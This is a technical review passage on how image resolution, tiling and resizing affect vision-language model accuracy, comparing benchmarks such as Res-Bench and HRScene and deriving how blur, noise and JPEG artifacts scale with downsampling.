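**Patch borders.** Native-resolution encoders have no tile seams, but they still divide the image into patches, and a small change in image size moves content relative to the patch borders. In the 1,600-by-910 image, rounding moves a word that starts at row 900 up to row 886, which is 6 pixels into a patch. In the 1,600-by-920 image, it moves the same word down to row 908, which is 12 pixels into a different patch. Patches can exchange information inside the encoder, so a patch border separates content less than a tile seam does. But the encoder does not completely cancel the shift. Schild and de Melo placed the same content in different parts of an image and compared the vectors inside a small Qwen2-VL model. The vectors became more alike in later layers but still clearly differed with position.

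A long, thin image can cause problems even when it produces no more tokens than a square one. A panorama of 8,192 by 256 pixels produces 2,048 tokens in Qwen3-VL, about the same as a square image 1,448 pixels on a side, but it has 512 columns of patches and the square has about 90. An encoder can calculate a position for column 512, but its training data may include few images that wide. Niu and colleagues found that common training sets contain too narrow a range of sizes and shapes to make full use of their encoder. In Schild and de Melo's padding experiments, long, thin images lowered accuracy more than squarer images with more tokens.

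Qwen2-VL splits the full-size phone photograph into 62,208 patches, so attention in each encoder layer must compare nearly 3.9 billion pairs of patches, versus about 330,000 in LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2.5-VL avoids most of these comparisons by limiting attention to small windows in most layers. The remaining layers still compare patches across the whole image.

The language model has a different difficulty, which is that its attention weights over all the tokens add up to 1, so a relevant detail competes with everything else in the image. Suppose a street sign occupies four tokens and needs half of the attention that goes to the picture. If the image has 576 visual tokens, each of the four must receive about 143 times the average weight of the others. If it has 15,552, each must receive almost 3,900 times as much. The problem arises when a larger image contains more scenery around a sign of the same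 size. Enlarging the same picture doesn't have this effect, because the sign then gets more tokens too.

To test whether surrounding content makes models less accurate, Schild and de Melo took a set of high-resolution photographs and painted everything irrelevant to the question white. All the models they tested became more accurate. The images kept their dimensions, so the improvement came from removing distracting content rather than from reducing the number of tokens.

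## Changing only the resolution: how often answers change

If image preparation causes a model to make mistakes, changing only an image's size should change some of the model's answers. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026. They disagree about which designs are most stable, partly because some shrank the images while others enlarged them, and because they scored the changes differently.

### Twelve sizes of the same picture

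*Res-Bench* tests eight models on 1,200 questions, showing each question's picture at 12 sizes. Its developers started from 13 existing benchmarks and kept only pictures more than 1,344 pixels wide and high. They dropped any question that both GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter InternVL-2.5 could answer without the picture. Reviewers then chose 200 questions for each of six abilities. The developers shrank every picture to 12 sizes, with the long side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112.

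The effect of image size depended on the task. Over the whole range of sizes, a straight line fitted to all the results rises by 2 percentage points for coarse perception, such as recognising an artistic style or a kind of scene, and by 46 points for reading text. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent on five of the 15 subtasks, by the length of the image's long side in pixels.

| Task | 112 | 224 | 448 | 784 | 1,344 |
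|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scene | 83.0 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Counting objects | 40.2 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Geometry problems | 29.3 | 22.8 | 29.3 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| Questions about documents | 20.9 | 30.9 | 59.7 | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| Extracting key facts from documents | 1.6 | 18.7 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 71.0 |

Reading accuracy changes abruptly at low resolutions, which a straight line doesn't show. On document questions, GPT-4o gained 39 points between 112 and 448 pixels but only 4 between 784 and 1,344. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports a similar threshold for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on another set of 1,584 questions. Accuracy stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% as the images shrank to 40% of their original size, then fell to 56.5% at 20% and 33.4% at 10%.

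Accuracy on counting and reasoning tasks moved up and down between neighbouring sizes, which *Res-Bench* treats as instability. Some of that movement comes from small samples. The statistics subtask has only 24 questions, so a single answer moves its score by more than 4 points.

### Are native-resolution models less stable?

*Res-Bench* concludes that native-resolution models reach higher peak accuracy but are less robust to changes in size than tiling models. The conclusion rests mainly on a score called absolute continuous error, or ACE. It adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, ignoring whether they are rises or falls:

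ACE = |A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A₁₂ − A₁₁|

Here A₁ is accuracy at the smallest size and A₁₂ is accuracy at the largest. Relative continuous error (RCE) divides ACE by the model's average accuracy, which makes weak and strong models comparable.

Both scores penalise steady improvement. A model whose accuracy rises steadily from 30% to 60% as image resolution increases has an ACE of 0.30, the same as an erratic model whose accuracy rises by 15 points and then falls by 15.

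Subtracting the net rise in accuracy, A₁₂ − A₁, from ACE separates the two cases. The result is twice the sum of the falls, because each fall adds to ACE and also reduces the net rise. The model that improves steadily then scores 0, and the erratic model still scores 0.30. The last two columns below show the published results after this correction, with accuracy as a fraction.

| Model | Design | Accuracy at 112 | Accuracy at 1,344 | ACE | Net rise | ACE minus net rise |
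|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | 0.362 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.062 |
| Kimi-VL | Native | 0.369 | 0.573 | 0.226 | 0.204 | 0.022 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiling | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.041 |
| InternVL-2.5 | Tiling | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.017 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Tiling | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed size | 0.333 | 0.404 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
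| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not public | 0.420 | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 0.423 | 0.567 | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.013 |

Most of the change ACE measured was improvement. The average gap between the two native models and the three tiling models shrinks from 0.079 to 0.023, and the groups now overlap, with Kimi-VL steadier than LLaVA-OneVision.

The remaining gap depends heavily on one step, from 1,008 to 1,120 pixels on the long side, where Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, or about 25 questions. If one answer in ten changed between neighbouring sizes, and changes in either direction were equally likely, chance alone would typically move accuracy by about 0.9 points. The 2.1-point fall is larger, but it is also the largest in dozens of comparisons. Five open models are too few to establish a difference between these designs.

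The native models did lose more accuracy at the smallest sizes, and users with small pictures would notice that, but this is a different problem from unpredictable answers.

### Borders, sharpening and mixed-size training

A small picture contains less detail and usually produces fewer tokens. *Res-Bench* separates these effects by adding white borders to small pictures, which adds tokens but no detail. The unpadded scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL. Pictures 448 pixels long scored 53.2% without a border, 55.3% when padded to 896 pixels and 52.5% when padded to 1,344. For 224-pixel pictures, the best padded score was only 0.8 points above the unpadded score.

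The developers suggest that a moderate number of extra tokens helps but too many dilute the model's attention. The differences are small, though, and the software may have affected them. The experiments used a modified version of VLMEvalKit, a toolkit whose Qwen2-VL settings enlarge small images to about a million pixels. If a similar minimum applied here, a picture with a wider border would have reached the encoder at a smaller size.

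They also used super-resolution to double 224-pixel pictures to 448 pixels, which raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%. Accuracy on real 448-pixel pictures was 53.2%, so super-resolution recovered about a third of the loss. The paper attributes the gain to restored visual information, but enlargement alone may have produced some or all of it. The paper does not compare super-resolution with plain enlargement, which beat every super-resolution method in tests by Pathak and colleagues.

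The third experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 628 pictures for spatial reasoning, each at all 12 sizes. Accuracy on spatial reasoning rose from 45.4% to 60.7%, and its RCE fell from 0.539 to 0.478. Across all six abilities, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, and ACE fell only from 0.224 to 0.220. RCE became worse for coarse perception and for reading text. The experiment did not include a model trained on the same pictures at a single size, so the gain may have come more from training on spatial reasoning than from the mixture of sizes.

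### Larger pictures with no new detail

Schild and de Melo instead tested ten models on images enlarged by 1.5 to 6 times, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. In one condition, they enlarged the image itself with a bicubic filter. In the others, they left its pixels unchanged and placed it on a larger white canvas, extended in one dimension or both.

They followed individual answers, which an accuracy curve can't do. If a model loses 100 correct answers at a new size and gains 100 others, its accuracy is unchanged and its ACE is zero, although 200 answers have changed. Their first score, the area under the scaling curve (AUSC), covers only questions that the model answered correctly on the original picture. If K₁ to K_M are the shares it still answers correctly at M successive sizes, then

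AUSC = [(K₁ + K₂)/2 + (K₂ + K₃)/2 + … + (K_{M−1} + K_M)/2] / (M − 1)

A score of 1 means that the model kept every correct answer. The second score, the prediction variance score (PVS), is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct when the image size changes, so a high value means that many errors were unstable.

The table gives AUSC for six of the models, with the picture in the centre of the canvas.

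| Model | Enlargement | Padding in one dimension | Padding in both dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.871 | 0.858 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.683 | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.890 | 0.521 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.719 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.751 | 0.723 | 0.673 |

Pixtral, a native-resolution model from Mistral, kept more of its correct answers than any other model when images were enlarged, but barely half of them under one-dimensional padding. Qwen3-VL-8B had the opposite weakness, and Schild and de Melo suggest that its training covered too narrow a range of detail per token. A model can be stable under one change of size and unstable under another, so a single robustness score for "resolution" can mislead.

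Padding in one dimension did more harm than padding in both for nine of the ten models, although it adds fewer tokens. In Qwen3-VL, a 640-by-480 picture produces 300 tokens, a canvas four times as wide produces 1,200, and a canvas four times as wide and four times as high produces 4,800. This suggests that blank tokens are not the main problem, since the largest canvas has the most of them.

Schild and de Melo blame the model's position signals, which the long, thin canvas pushes outside the range covered by the shapes seen in training. The newer Qwen models handle such canvases better than Qwen2-VL, which would be consistent with more varied training. But the largest column number is the same on both canvases, so unfamiliar column numbers alone can't explain the difference. The long canvas is unusual in combining many columns with few rows. In a tiling model, a long canvas also changes the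 grid of tiles.

When the picture is in the top-left corner of the padded canvas, a native-resolution model cuts it into almost the same patches as it did before padding, with the same row and column numbers, as long as the canvas fits the pixel limit. Yet with one-dimensional padding, Qwen2-VL-7B kept only 73.3% of its correct answers in this position, fewer than with the picture in the centre. Shifted patch borders therefore can't account for most of those losses.

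LLaVA-1.5 is the exception to the pattern. Its input size is fixed, so extending the canvas in both dimensions always shrinks the picture, while extending it in only one may not, depending on the picture's shape and how the software makes the input square.

### How many errors can another size correct?

PVS ranged from 0.29 to 0.49 across conditions. Schild and de Melo infer that a substantial share of errors come from how the original image was divided into tokens, and only a small fraction from a basic inability to answer. If so, much of the error on standard benchmarks would come from how images are prepared.

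Some corrections happen by chance, however. One of the five benchmarks, MME, asks yes-or-no questions, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Another, MMStar, offers four choices. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the five benchmarks and it guessed at random at every new size, it would correct half of its errors on MME and a quarter of those on MMStar. That is 15% of all its errors, even if it corrected none on the other three benchmarks.

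The paper doesn't report what share of errors a model corrects by chance, such as when it sees a trivially altered copy of the image at the same size. The scoring also adds some noise, because GPT-5-nano graded the answers that software could not match, and its grades agreed with those of human reviewers on slightly more than 97% of a sample of 500.

Other figures in the same paper suggest that PVS overstates how often one change of size helps. For Llama-3.2, an average of 8.3% of all answers went from wrong to right. Since half its original answers were wrong, that is 16.6% of its errors, but its PVS is 0.477. Across all ten models, the same calculation gives between 9% and 20%. By the published definition of PVS, these percentages should roughly match the PVS scores. PVS would be higher if it counted an error as corrected whenever any of several sizes corrected it.

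Counting a question whenever at least one altered version changes the result inflates the total quickly. Llama-3.2 answered 38.7% of all questions wrongly at first but correctly in at least one altered version, which is 77% of its errors. Eight independent attempts, each with a 16.6% chance of being correct, would also reach 77%. A model guessing at random among four choices would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) shows a milder form of the same effect. Text laid over the picture, the most disruptive of its harmless alterations, changed at least one of a small Qwen3-VL model's answers for 23.9% of images. Counting changes from any type of alteration raised the figure to 37.6%.

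The correction rate of 9% to 20% for each altered version is close to the 15% in the guessing example. This doesn't mean every correction was luck, because models don't guess afresh on every question they get wrong. But the published figures aren't enough to distinguish errors caused by image preparation from answers the model was unsure of anyway.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures by a few pixels, rescaled them with padding, and reworded the questions. Answers that stayed the same were far more likely to be correct, and the pattern of stability in small open models helped predict which questions larger commercial models would get right. Changes therefore tend to occur on questions that are hard for models, which is a reason to think uncertainty matters.

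### A difference of one pixel

A fair test needs a comparison in which the image changes just as much but is prepared the same way. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, used pairs of images that differ by one pixel in width or height. In half the pairs, the extra pixel moves the image across a threshold, so it gets a different grid of tiles or tokens. In the control pairs, made from the same photographs at nearly the same size, the grid stays the same. The researchers measured how often answers switched between right and wrong, in either direction, when the grid changed, and subtracted the rate for the control pairs.

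Across seven models and four benchmarks, crossing a threshold changed the correctness of an extra 5.6% of answers. Averages for individual models ranged from 3.8 to 10.5 points. The highest was for InternVL3-8B, which was tested on small samples, including only 22 questions on one benchmark. Native resolution did not clearly reduce these changes. The three Qwen models, which use it, averaged 4.7 points, while the other models averaged 4.8 without InternVL3-8B and 6.2 with it.

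Resizing an image to fit the new grid also alters its pixels slightly, so the researchers processed each image with both grids. In all four model families, switching grids while keeping the same image changed more answers than switching images while keeping the same grid, by 3.6 to 7.9 points. Using the same grid for both images in a pair made the answers agree more often. The larger grid also raised accuracy by 3.0 points for MiniCPM-V-4.5 and 2.0 points for LLaVA-NeXT, while using more tokens, but did not change accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B.

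In one example, removing one row of pixels from an image made MiniCPM-V cut it into two tiles instead of four. The model's answer for the number under the name "Lopez" then changed from 24, which was correct, to 1. When told where to look, the model answered 24 from the same tokens that had led to the wrong answer.

They repeated this check on 300 errors that a different grid could correct. In 178 of them (59%), the model could still transcribe the full answer when told what to read, so the information had reached the language model, which had failed to use it. This share can't be applied to errors in general, because the test covered only failures caused by tiny changes that removed hardly any detail from the picture.

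Lin and colleagues found similar evidence in LLaVA-NeXT by blocking the language model's attention to the tokens containing the answer. After subtracting the effect of blocking equally many other tokens, they found that this changed 82% of answers under the grid that had led to a correct answer, but only 39% under the grid that had led to an error. The model had therefore been relying less on the relevant part of the picture when it made the error. When the researchers told it explicitly what to read, blocking had about the same effect under both grids.

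Asking the models to check their answers fixed only 18.5% of the 178 errors. Further help, including pointing them to the right part of the image and having them transcribe text before answering, brought the total to 97%. That total counts an error as fixed if any of several methods worked, and some methods used notes from people who knew the answer. The result is evidence that the models had the information, but ordinary users could not get the same improvement.

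### Small objects and large canvases

Two benchmarks from 2025 vary size in ways that are easy to confuse with resolution. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) introduced V²R-Bench, which changes the position, size, direction and background of an object inside the picture. The object's width ranges from half to one-twentieth of the background's, but the picture itself need not change size.

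For the LLaVA model that Fan and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy dropped as the object shrank and levelled off when the object filled 1/100 of the picture's area. They compare this to a limit of human eyesight. In LLaVA-1.5's input, an object of that size would be 34 pixels wide, or between two and three patches. The levelling off may not be a separate effect, because accuracy can't fall further once it reaches its lowest point.

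The overall robustness score is a poor basis for ranking designs. It combines measures of how similar a model's answers are with a consistency score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the altered pictures, so a model that is always wrong does well. When objects changed position, Phi-3-Vision identified only 1.5% of them but scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness, while GPT-4o identified 31.5% and scored 98.3. Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo also have identical values for seven of their eight robustness figures, which suggests a copying error.

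In *HRScene*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed an ordinary photograph in one cell of an otherwise white grid and asked a question about it. They increased the grid from a single cell to a ten-by-ten grid. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Design | Photograph alone | 3 × 3 grid | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Native | 84.1 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
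| Qwen2-VL-7B | Native | 85.9 | 84.2 | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| InternVL2-40B | Tiling | 84.5 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Tiling | 72.5 | 69.1 | 66.1 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | Tiling | 72.1 | 49.7 | 34.3 | 24.0 |

The native models were the most robust, but the tiling models differ from one another far more than InternVL2 differs from Qwen2-VL-7B. Pixel limits probably explain part of this pattern. Qwen2-VL's own limit is more than five times the area of 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, so a photograph on a large canvas can reach its encoder with much more detail.

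*HRScene* also measures how much accuracy depends on the photograph's place in the grid, using the gap between accuracy in the best cell and average accuracy. Chance inflates this gap, because even if all 100 cells were equally easy, the best would still score about 2.5 standard errors above average. One published gap is impossible under this definition. Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 63.9% on the largest grid with a gap of 39.9 points, which would put its best cell at 103.8%.

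A smaller test in the same paper changed only resolution. The researchers shrank large images in steps from 90% to 10% of their size and gave them to Qwen2-VL-7B. The model did best at about 1,840 pixels on driving scenes and about 3,628 on HR-Bench. More pixels did not always help, and the best size depended on the images.

### Why the studies disagree about designs

Qwen2.5-VL has the worst ACE of the eight models in *Res-Bench*, at 0.299. In Schild and de Melo's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the best ACE of ten models, at 0.054. The opposite rankings make sense because the tests change image size in opposite directions. *Res-Bench* removes detail by shrinking pictures to as little as 112 pixels. Schild and de Melo add pixels or blank space, which removes detail only if the enlarged picture exceeds the model's limit.

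The size-matched test in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* suggests that tiling models may benefit from enlargement on very small pictures. MiniCPM-o does not fit this explanation well, because it is a tiling model but did no better than the native models at 112 pixels. On very large canvases, models with a high pixel limit have the advantage instead, and these were the native models in *HRScene*.

Qwen2-VL-72B scored 80.8% on galaxy photographs up to 20,000 pixels across, while GPT-4o scored 68.7%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues credit native resolution for Qwen2-VL-72B's lead. GPT-4o was ahead on a set of images of about 1,000 pixels. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of native resolution, because the two models differ in training as well as in how they prepare images, and GPT-4o also had a limit on file size.

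Fan and colleagues conclude more broadly that the problem comes from joining a separate vision encoder to a language model. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors before and after the connector. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy at naming an arrow's direction fell from 82.6% to 11.7%, while for Qwen2-VL it stayed at 100%. They call the loss irrecoverable, but in their main results the complete LLaVA-1.5 model, which receives those same vectors, named about 40% of directions correctly. The information must have passed through the connector in a form that a simple classifier couldn't extract. They also found that training on more varied pictures helped little, but say they probably used too few pictures, so it is unclear whether better training could solve the problem without a new design.

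## How resizing alters blur, noise and compression

Researchers who test robustness to blur or noise usually corrupt the image file before the model's own software resizes it. *RECAP* (2026), on visual reasoning, and *Seeing without Looking* (2026), on whether benchmarks require vision, both follow this order. Resizing also changes the corruption, so two images with the same blur setting can reach the encoder with very different amounts of blur. For most common corruptions, the amount that reaches the encoder can be calculated from the shrink factor, r.

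### Blur and noise

Let s be the width of a Gaussian blur, meaning the standard deviation of its bell-shaped weights in pixels. Shrinking an image divides every distance in it by r, so the blur becomes s/r pixels wide. The resampling filter adds some smoothing of its own. The widths of successive blurs combine as squares, which gives

total blur after resizing = √((s/r)² + c²)

Here c is the filter's width in new pixels, about 0.3 for a box filter and 0.4 for an anti-aliased bilinear one. The filter smooths clean images by the same amount, so the part of the blur due to the corruption is s/r.

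For noise, suppose the software adds an independent random number to every pixel, with a standard deviation of n on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Averaging k such numbers divides their standard deviation by √k. A box filter averages r² old pixels into each new one, so

noise after resizing = n/√(r²) = n/r

Anti-aliased bilinear and bicubic filters leave slightly less, about 0.67n/r and 0.81n/r.

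Suppose a tester applies a blur of 2.5 pixels and noise of 0.10 to two images, and a model with a fixed input size then shrinks both to 336 pixels wide.

| | 512-pixel image | 4,032-pixel photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink factor, r | 1.52 | 12 |
| Blur after resizing | 1.6 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
| Noise after resizing | 0.066 | 0.008 |
| The same noise, in grey levels out of 255 | 17 | 2 |
| Contrast that the blur leaves in stripes repeating every 4 new pixels | 4% | 95% |

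The small image is badly degraded when it reaches the encoder, while the large one is almost clean, even though its noise is obvious when you zoom in on the original.

Both formulas assume anti-aliasing. Without it, a bilinear filter uses only four old pixels for each new one, so at r = 12 the noise falls to n/2 instead of n/12. The noise formula also assumes that the random numbers are independent. Cameras smooth and compress their pictures, which can turn single-pixel noise into grains several pixels wide. If the grains are g pixels wide, with g smaller than r, the noise falls only to about gn/r.

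The noise formula also fails for scanned documents, because pixel values cannot go below black or above white. Noise can only brighten black ink and darken white paper, on average by about 0.4n, and averaging does not remove these shifts because each always goes in the same direction. With n = 0.10, the contrast between ink and paper falls by 8% at any shrink factor. Impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, reduces contrast more strongly. If it replaces a fifth of the pixels, contrast falls by a fifth, however much the image is shrunk.

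Blur from a real lens also differs from blur added by software. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point over a fixed share of the view, so a camera with more pixels records the same blur across more of them. A blur that covers 1% of a picture's width is 3.4 pixels wide after the picture is resized to 336 pixels wide, whatever its original size. In a large photograph, 2.5 pixels of added blur covers a much smaller share of the width, so a test that uses it may be a poor guide to how models handle badly focused photographs.

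### Blur before and after resizing

*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026) tested the blur formula, s/r, on networks that classify cells in microscope images. The researchers blurred some images after shrinking them to 40 by 40 pixels and others before shrinking, with the blur width multiplied by the original image size in pixels divided by 40. If the formula is right, both should lower scores equally. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which count every cell type equally, in per cent. Blur widths are in pixels of the small image.

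| Network | No blur | 0.8, before | 0.8, after | 1.6, before | 1.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 55.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 43.5 | 44.5 |
| CustomViT | 91.7 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| UNI | 78.0 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 46.5 |

Scores for blurring before and after resizing never differed by more than 2 points, even where the blur lowered them by more than 30. A blur of 0.2 pixels, the amount left in the phone photograph above, changed the scores by less than a tenth of a point. The size of the losses does not apply to multimodal models, because a blur of 1.6 pixels is a much larger share of a 40-pixel image than of a 336-pixel one.

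Equally direct tests of the noise formula are hard to find. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) added mild or strong noise to medical images, shrank them and used them for training. Strong noise lowered accuracy by at most about two points more than mild noise did. Such a small difference would be expected if shrinking had removed most of the noise in both cases, but the experiment had no full-size version for comparison.

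### Compression, pixelation, motion and fog

Other corruptions also have a size in pixels, and r divides it in the same way. Fog does not.

| Corruption in the original | In the 512-pixel image after resizing | In the 4,032-pixel photograph after resizing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG blocks 8 pixels wide | 5.3 pixels | 0.7 pixels |
| Pixelation into 4-pixel squares | 2.6 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| A motion streak 20 pixels long | 13 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
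| Fog that removes 40% of the contrast | 40% | 40% |

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For each block, it stores the average brightness and a set of finer patterns, all rounded more coarsely at lower quality. If a box filter shrinks the image by a factor of exactly 8 and its edges line up with the blocks, only the averages remain, and the blocky pattern visible at full size disappears. At quality 10, the usual settings round each average in steps of 10 grey levels, so it is wrong by at most about 5 levels out of 255. Colour errors take more shrinking to remove, because JPEG files often store colour at half resolution, in blocks that cover an area 16 pixels across.

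Software often sets pixelation as a fraction of the image's size. If it keeps a quarter of the pixels along each side, the 4,032-pixel-wide phone photograph still has 1,008 squares across, or three for every pixel across a 336-pixel model input. The 512-pixel image has only 128. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) notes that shrinking by a constant factor harms large images less than small ones. It therefore resizes every image to 256 pixels on the short side before degrading it.

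Fog mixes each pixel value v with a haze of brightness w, giving (1 − f)v + fw, where f is the fog's density. Averaging a block of these pixels gives the same mixture of the block's average and the haze, so the fog's density doesn't depend on r. Averaging also preserves changes in brightness and contrast. It weakens only the fine texture in artificial fog.

Resizing can turn one corruption into another. *Seeing without Looking* blends each picture with random noise in fixed proportions. When the blend is half picture and half noise, heavy shrinking averages out most of the noise but leaves the picture at half its contrast, so the test becomes closer to one of low contrast than one of noise. *RECAP* combines corruptions that scale differently. In a photograph shrunk 12-fold in width and height, its strongest noise would fall from 0.2 to about 0.017, and a distracting icon 40 pixels wide would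 shrink to about 3 pixels. Its test that blanks out cells of a 14-by-14 grid would stay just as severe, because the grid always covers the whole picture.

A tester can avoid the problem by scaling the setting with the image's size. *DISTRACT* (Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar, 2026), a study of models that track objects in video, sets the width of the blur as a fraction of the frame's shorter side. A blur of 0.8% is then 2 pixels wide in a frame resized to 336 by 252, whatever the video's original size. The study's noise and JPEG settings do not scale with frame size, so those corruptions still weaken as r rises.

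### What different designs receive

The example settings, applied to the phone photograph, give very different inputs under the designs and default limits described earlier.

| Model | r | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (fixed size) | 12 | 0.2 pixels | 0.008 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD (up to 6 tiles) | 6.75 | 0.4 pixels | 0.015 |
| InternVL (up to 12 tiles) | 2.25 | 1.1 pixels | 0.044 |
| Qwen2-VL (native resolution) | 1 | 2.5 pixels | 0.10 |

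A fixed-size model can therefore look robust because shrinking removed the corruption before the image reached the encoder. Qwen2-VL receives all of the corruption. A tiling model receives the photograph at two noise levels. InternVL's thumbnail has noise of only about 0.013, and its tiles have more than three times as much.

The native-resolution model still receives more information, because the shrunken picture can always be computed from the full-size one. LLaVA-1.5 loses little accuracy to the blur partly because shrinking had already removed most of the detail that the blur destroys. A smaller drop in accuracy does not mean that a model answers more questions correctly. Shrinking might still help in practice if a model trained mostly on clean pictures is bad at averaging out noise itself.

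When an image contains small text, downscaling reduces the noise but also shrinks the letters. The next table shows the effect of the same blur and noise on the A4 scan with 10-point type.

| r | Height of capitals | Spacing of the strokes in an "e" | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 pixels | 8 pixels | 0.10 |
| 2 | 15 pixels | 4 pixels | 0.05 |
| 4 | 7 pixels | 2 pixels, the sampling limit | 0.025 |
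| 10.4 | 2.8 pixels | Lost | 0.010 |

The blur leaves the strokes with about 15% of their contrast. At full size, this remaining contrast barely exceeds the noise in a single pixel. Halving the image halves the noise and preserves the strokes, so a model might read the page better. By r = 4 the strokes have almost merged, and at LLaVA-1.5's input size the page has almost no noise but is unreadable.

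Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested how 18 image corruptions affect six models' accuracy on 100 questions that depend on reading. They adjusted every corruption to the same four levels of visible change, as measured by a neural network. Pixelation lowered accuracy by 46% relative to clean images, glass blur by 45%, Gaussian noise by 12% and fog by 4%. Damage to the shapes of letters thus reduced accuracy far more than noise or haze that looked equally strong.

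In their finished benchmark, Cheng and colleagues set the strength of several corruptions in pixels, such as motion blur with a kernel of 5 to 7 pixels, so the same level degrades a large scan less than a small image. In the worst condition, models kept an average of 68% of their accuracy on charts, tables and geometry diagrams, compared with 83% on documents and other text. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of charts and tables, but if those images are also smaller, the pixel settings could explain some of it.

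### Tests on multimodal models

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, expected the opposite pattern, in which a model with flexible resolution may partly make up for blur, while a fixed-resolution encoder loses fine detail more readily. Erol compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model whose encoder Erol classes as fixed-resolution. On 100 images that both models had handled correctly, blur with a width setting of 2.0 pixels reduced each model's accuracy from 100% to 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 7 points for the drop.

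The tie is inconclusive because the models differ about fourteenfold in size, and Qwen ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits while SmolVLM2 used 16. Erol acknowledges this and added two controls. Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16 bits stayed at 97% under blur, and the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 81% to 77%. Erol takes these results as hints that compressing the weights makes a model more sensitive to blur and that larger models resist it better. But each change amounts to three or four answers. The selection of images also biases the comparison, because the two original models started at 100% and could only lose answers, while the controls could also gain them.

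The blur was also too mild to distinguish the designs. Erol's software cut the Gaussian kernel off at 5 by 5 pixels, which reduced its effective width to about 1.3 pixels. The images come from COCO, whose photographs are typically 640 pixels on the long side, so even shrinking them to 512 pixels would only have reduced the blur from 1.3 pixels to 1.0. Scoring was lenient too, since a caption counted as correct if it shared one content word with the reference. Captions probably made up about 70 of the 100 items, judging by how many images of each kind qualified.

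Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) make a comparison closer to the prediction in *Response Wide Shut?*. They asked several models, including the fixed-size LLaVA-1.5 and the tiling LLaVA-NeXT, to name the main object in photographs from Pascal VOC, an object-recognition dataset, with and without seven corruptions. The scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Corruption | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
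| None | 90.2 | 94.1 |
| Noise, average of four kinds | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Motion blur | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Defocus blur | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Snow | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Average of all seven | 87.4 | 87.3 |

Corruption lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 2.8 points on average and LLaVA-NeXT's by 6.8, so by the usual measure LLaVA-1.5, the fixed-size model, is more than twice as robust. But the two were equally accurate overall on corrupted images, and LLaVA-NeXT's drop was larger because it was more accurate on clean ones. LLaVA-NeXT fell behind only under noise, where shrinking the image should help a fixed-size model most.

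Resolution is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Pascal VOC photographs are typically about 500 pixels across, so LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them by a factor of only about 1.5. When Chandhok and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoders' vectors, the losses were much closer, at 6.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.6 for LLaVA-NeXT, so much of the gap arose after the encoder. The two models were also trained differently, and Chandhok and colleagues do not attribute the difference to resolution.

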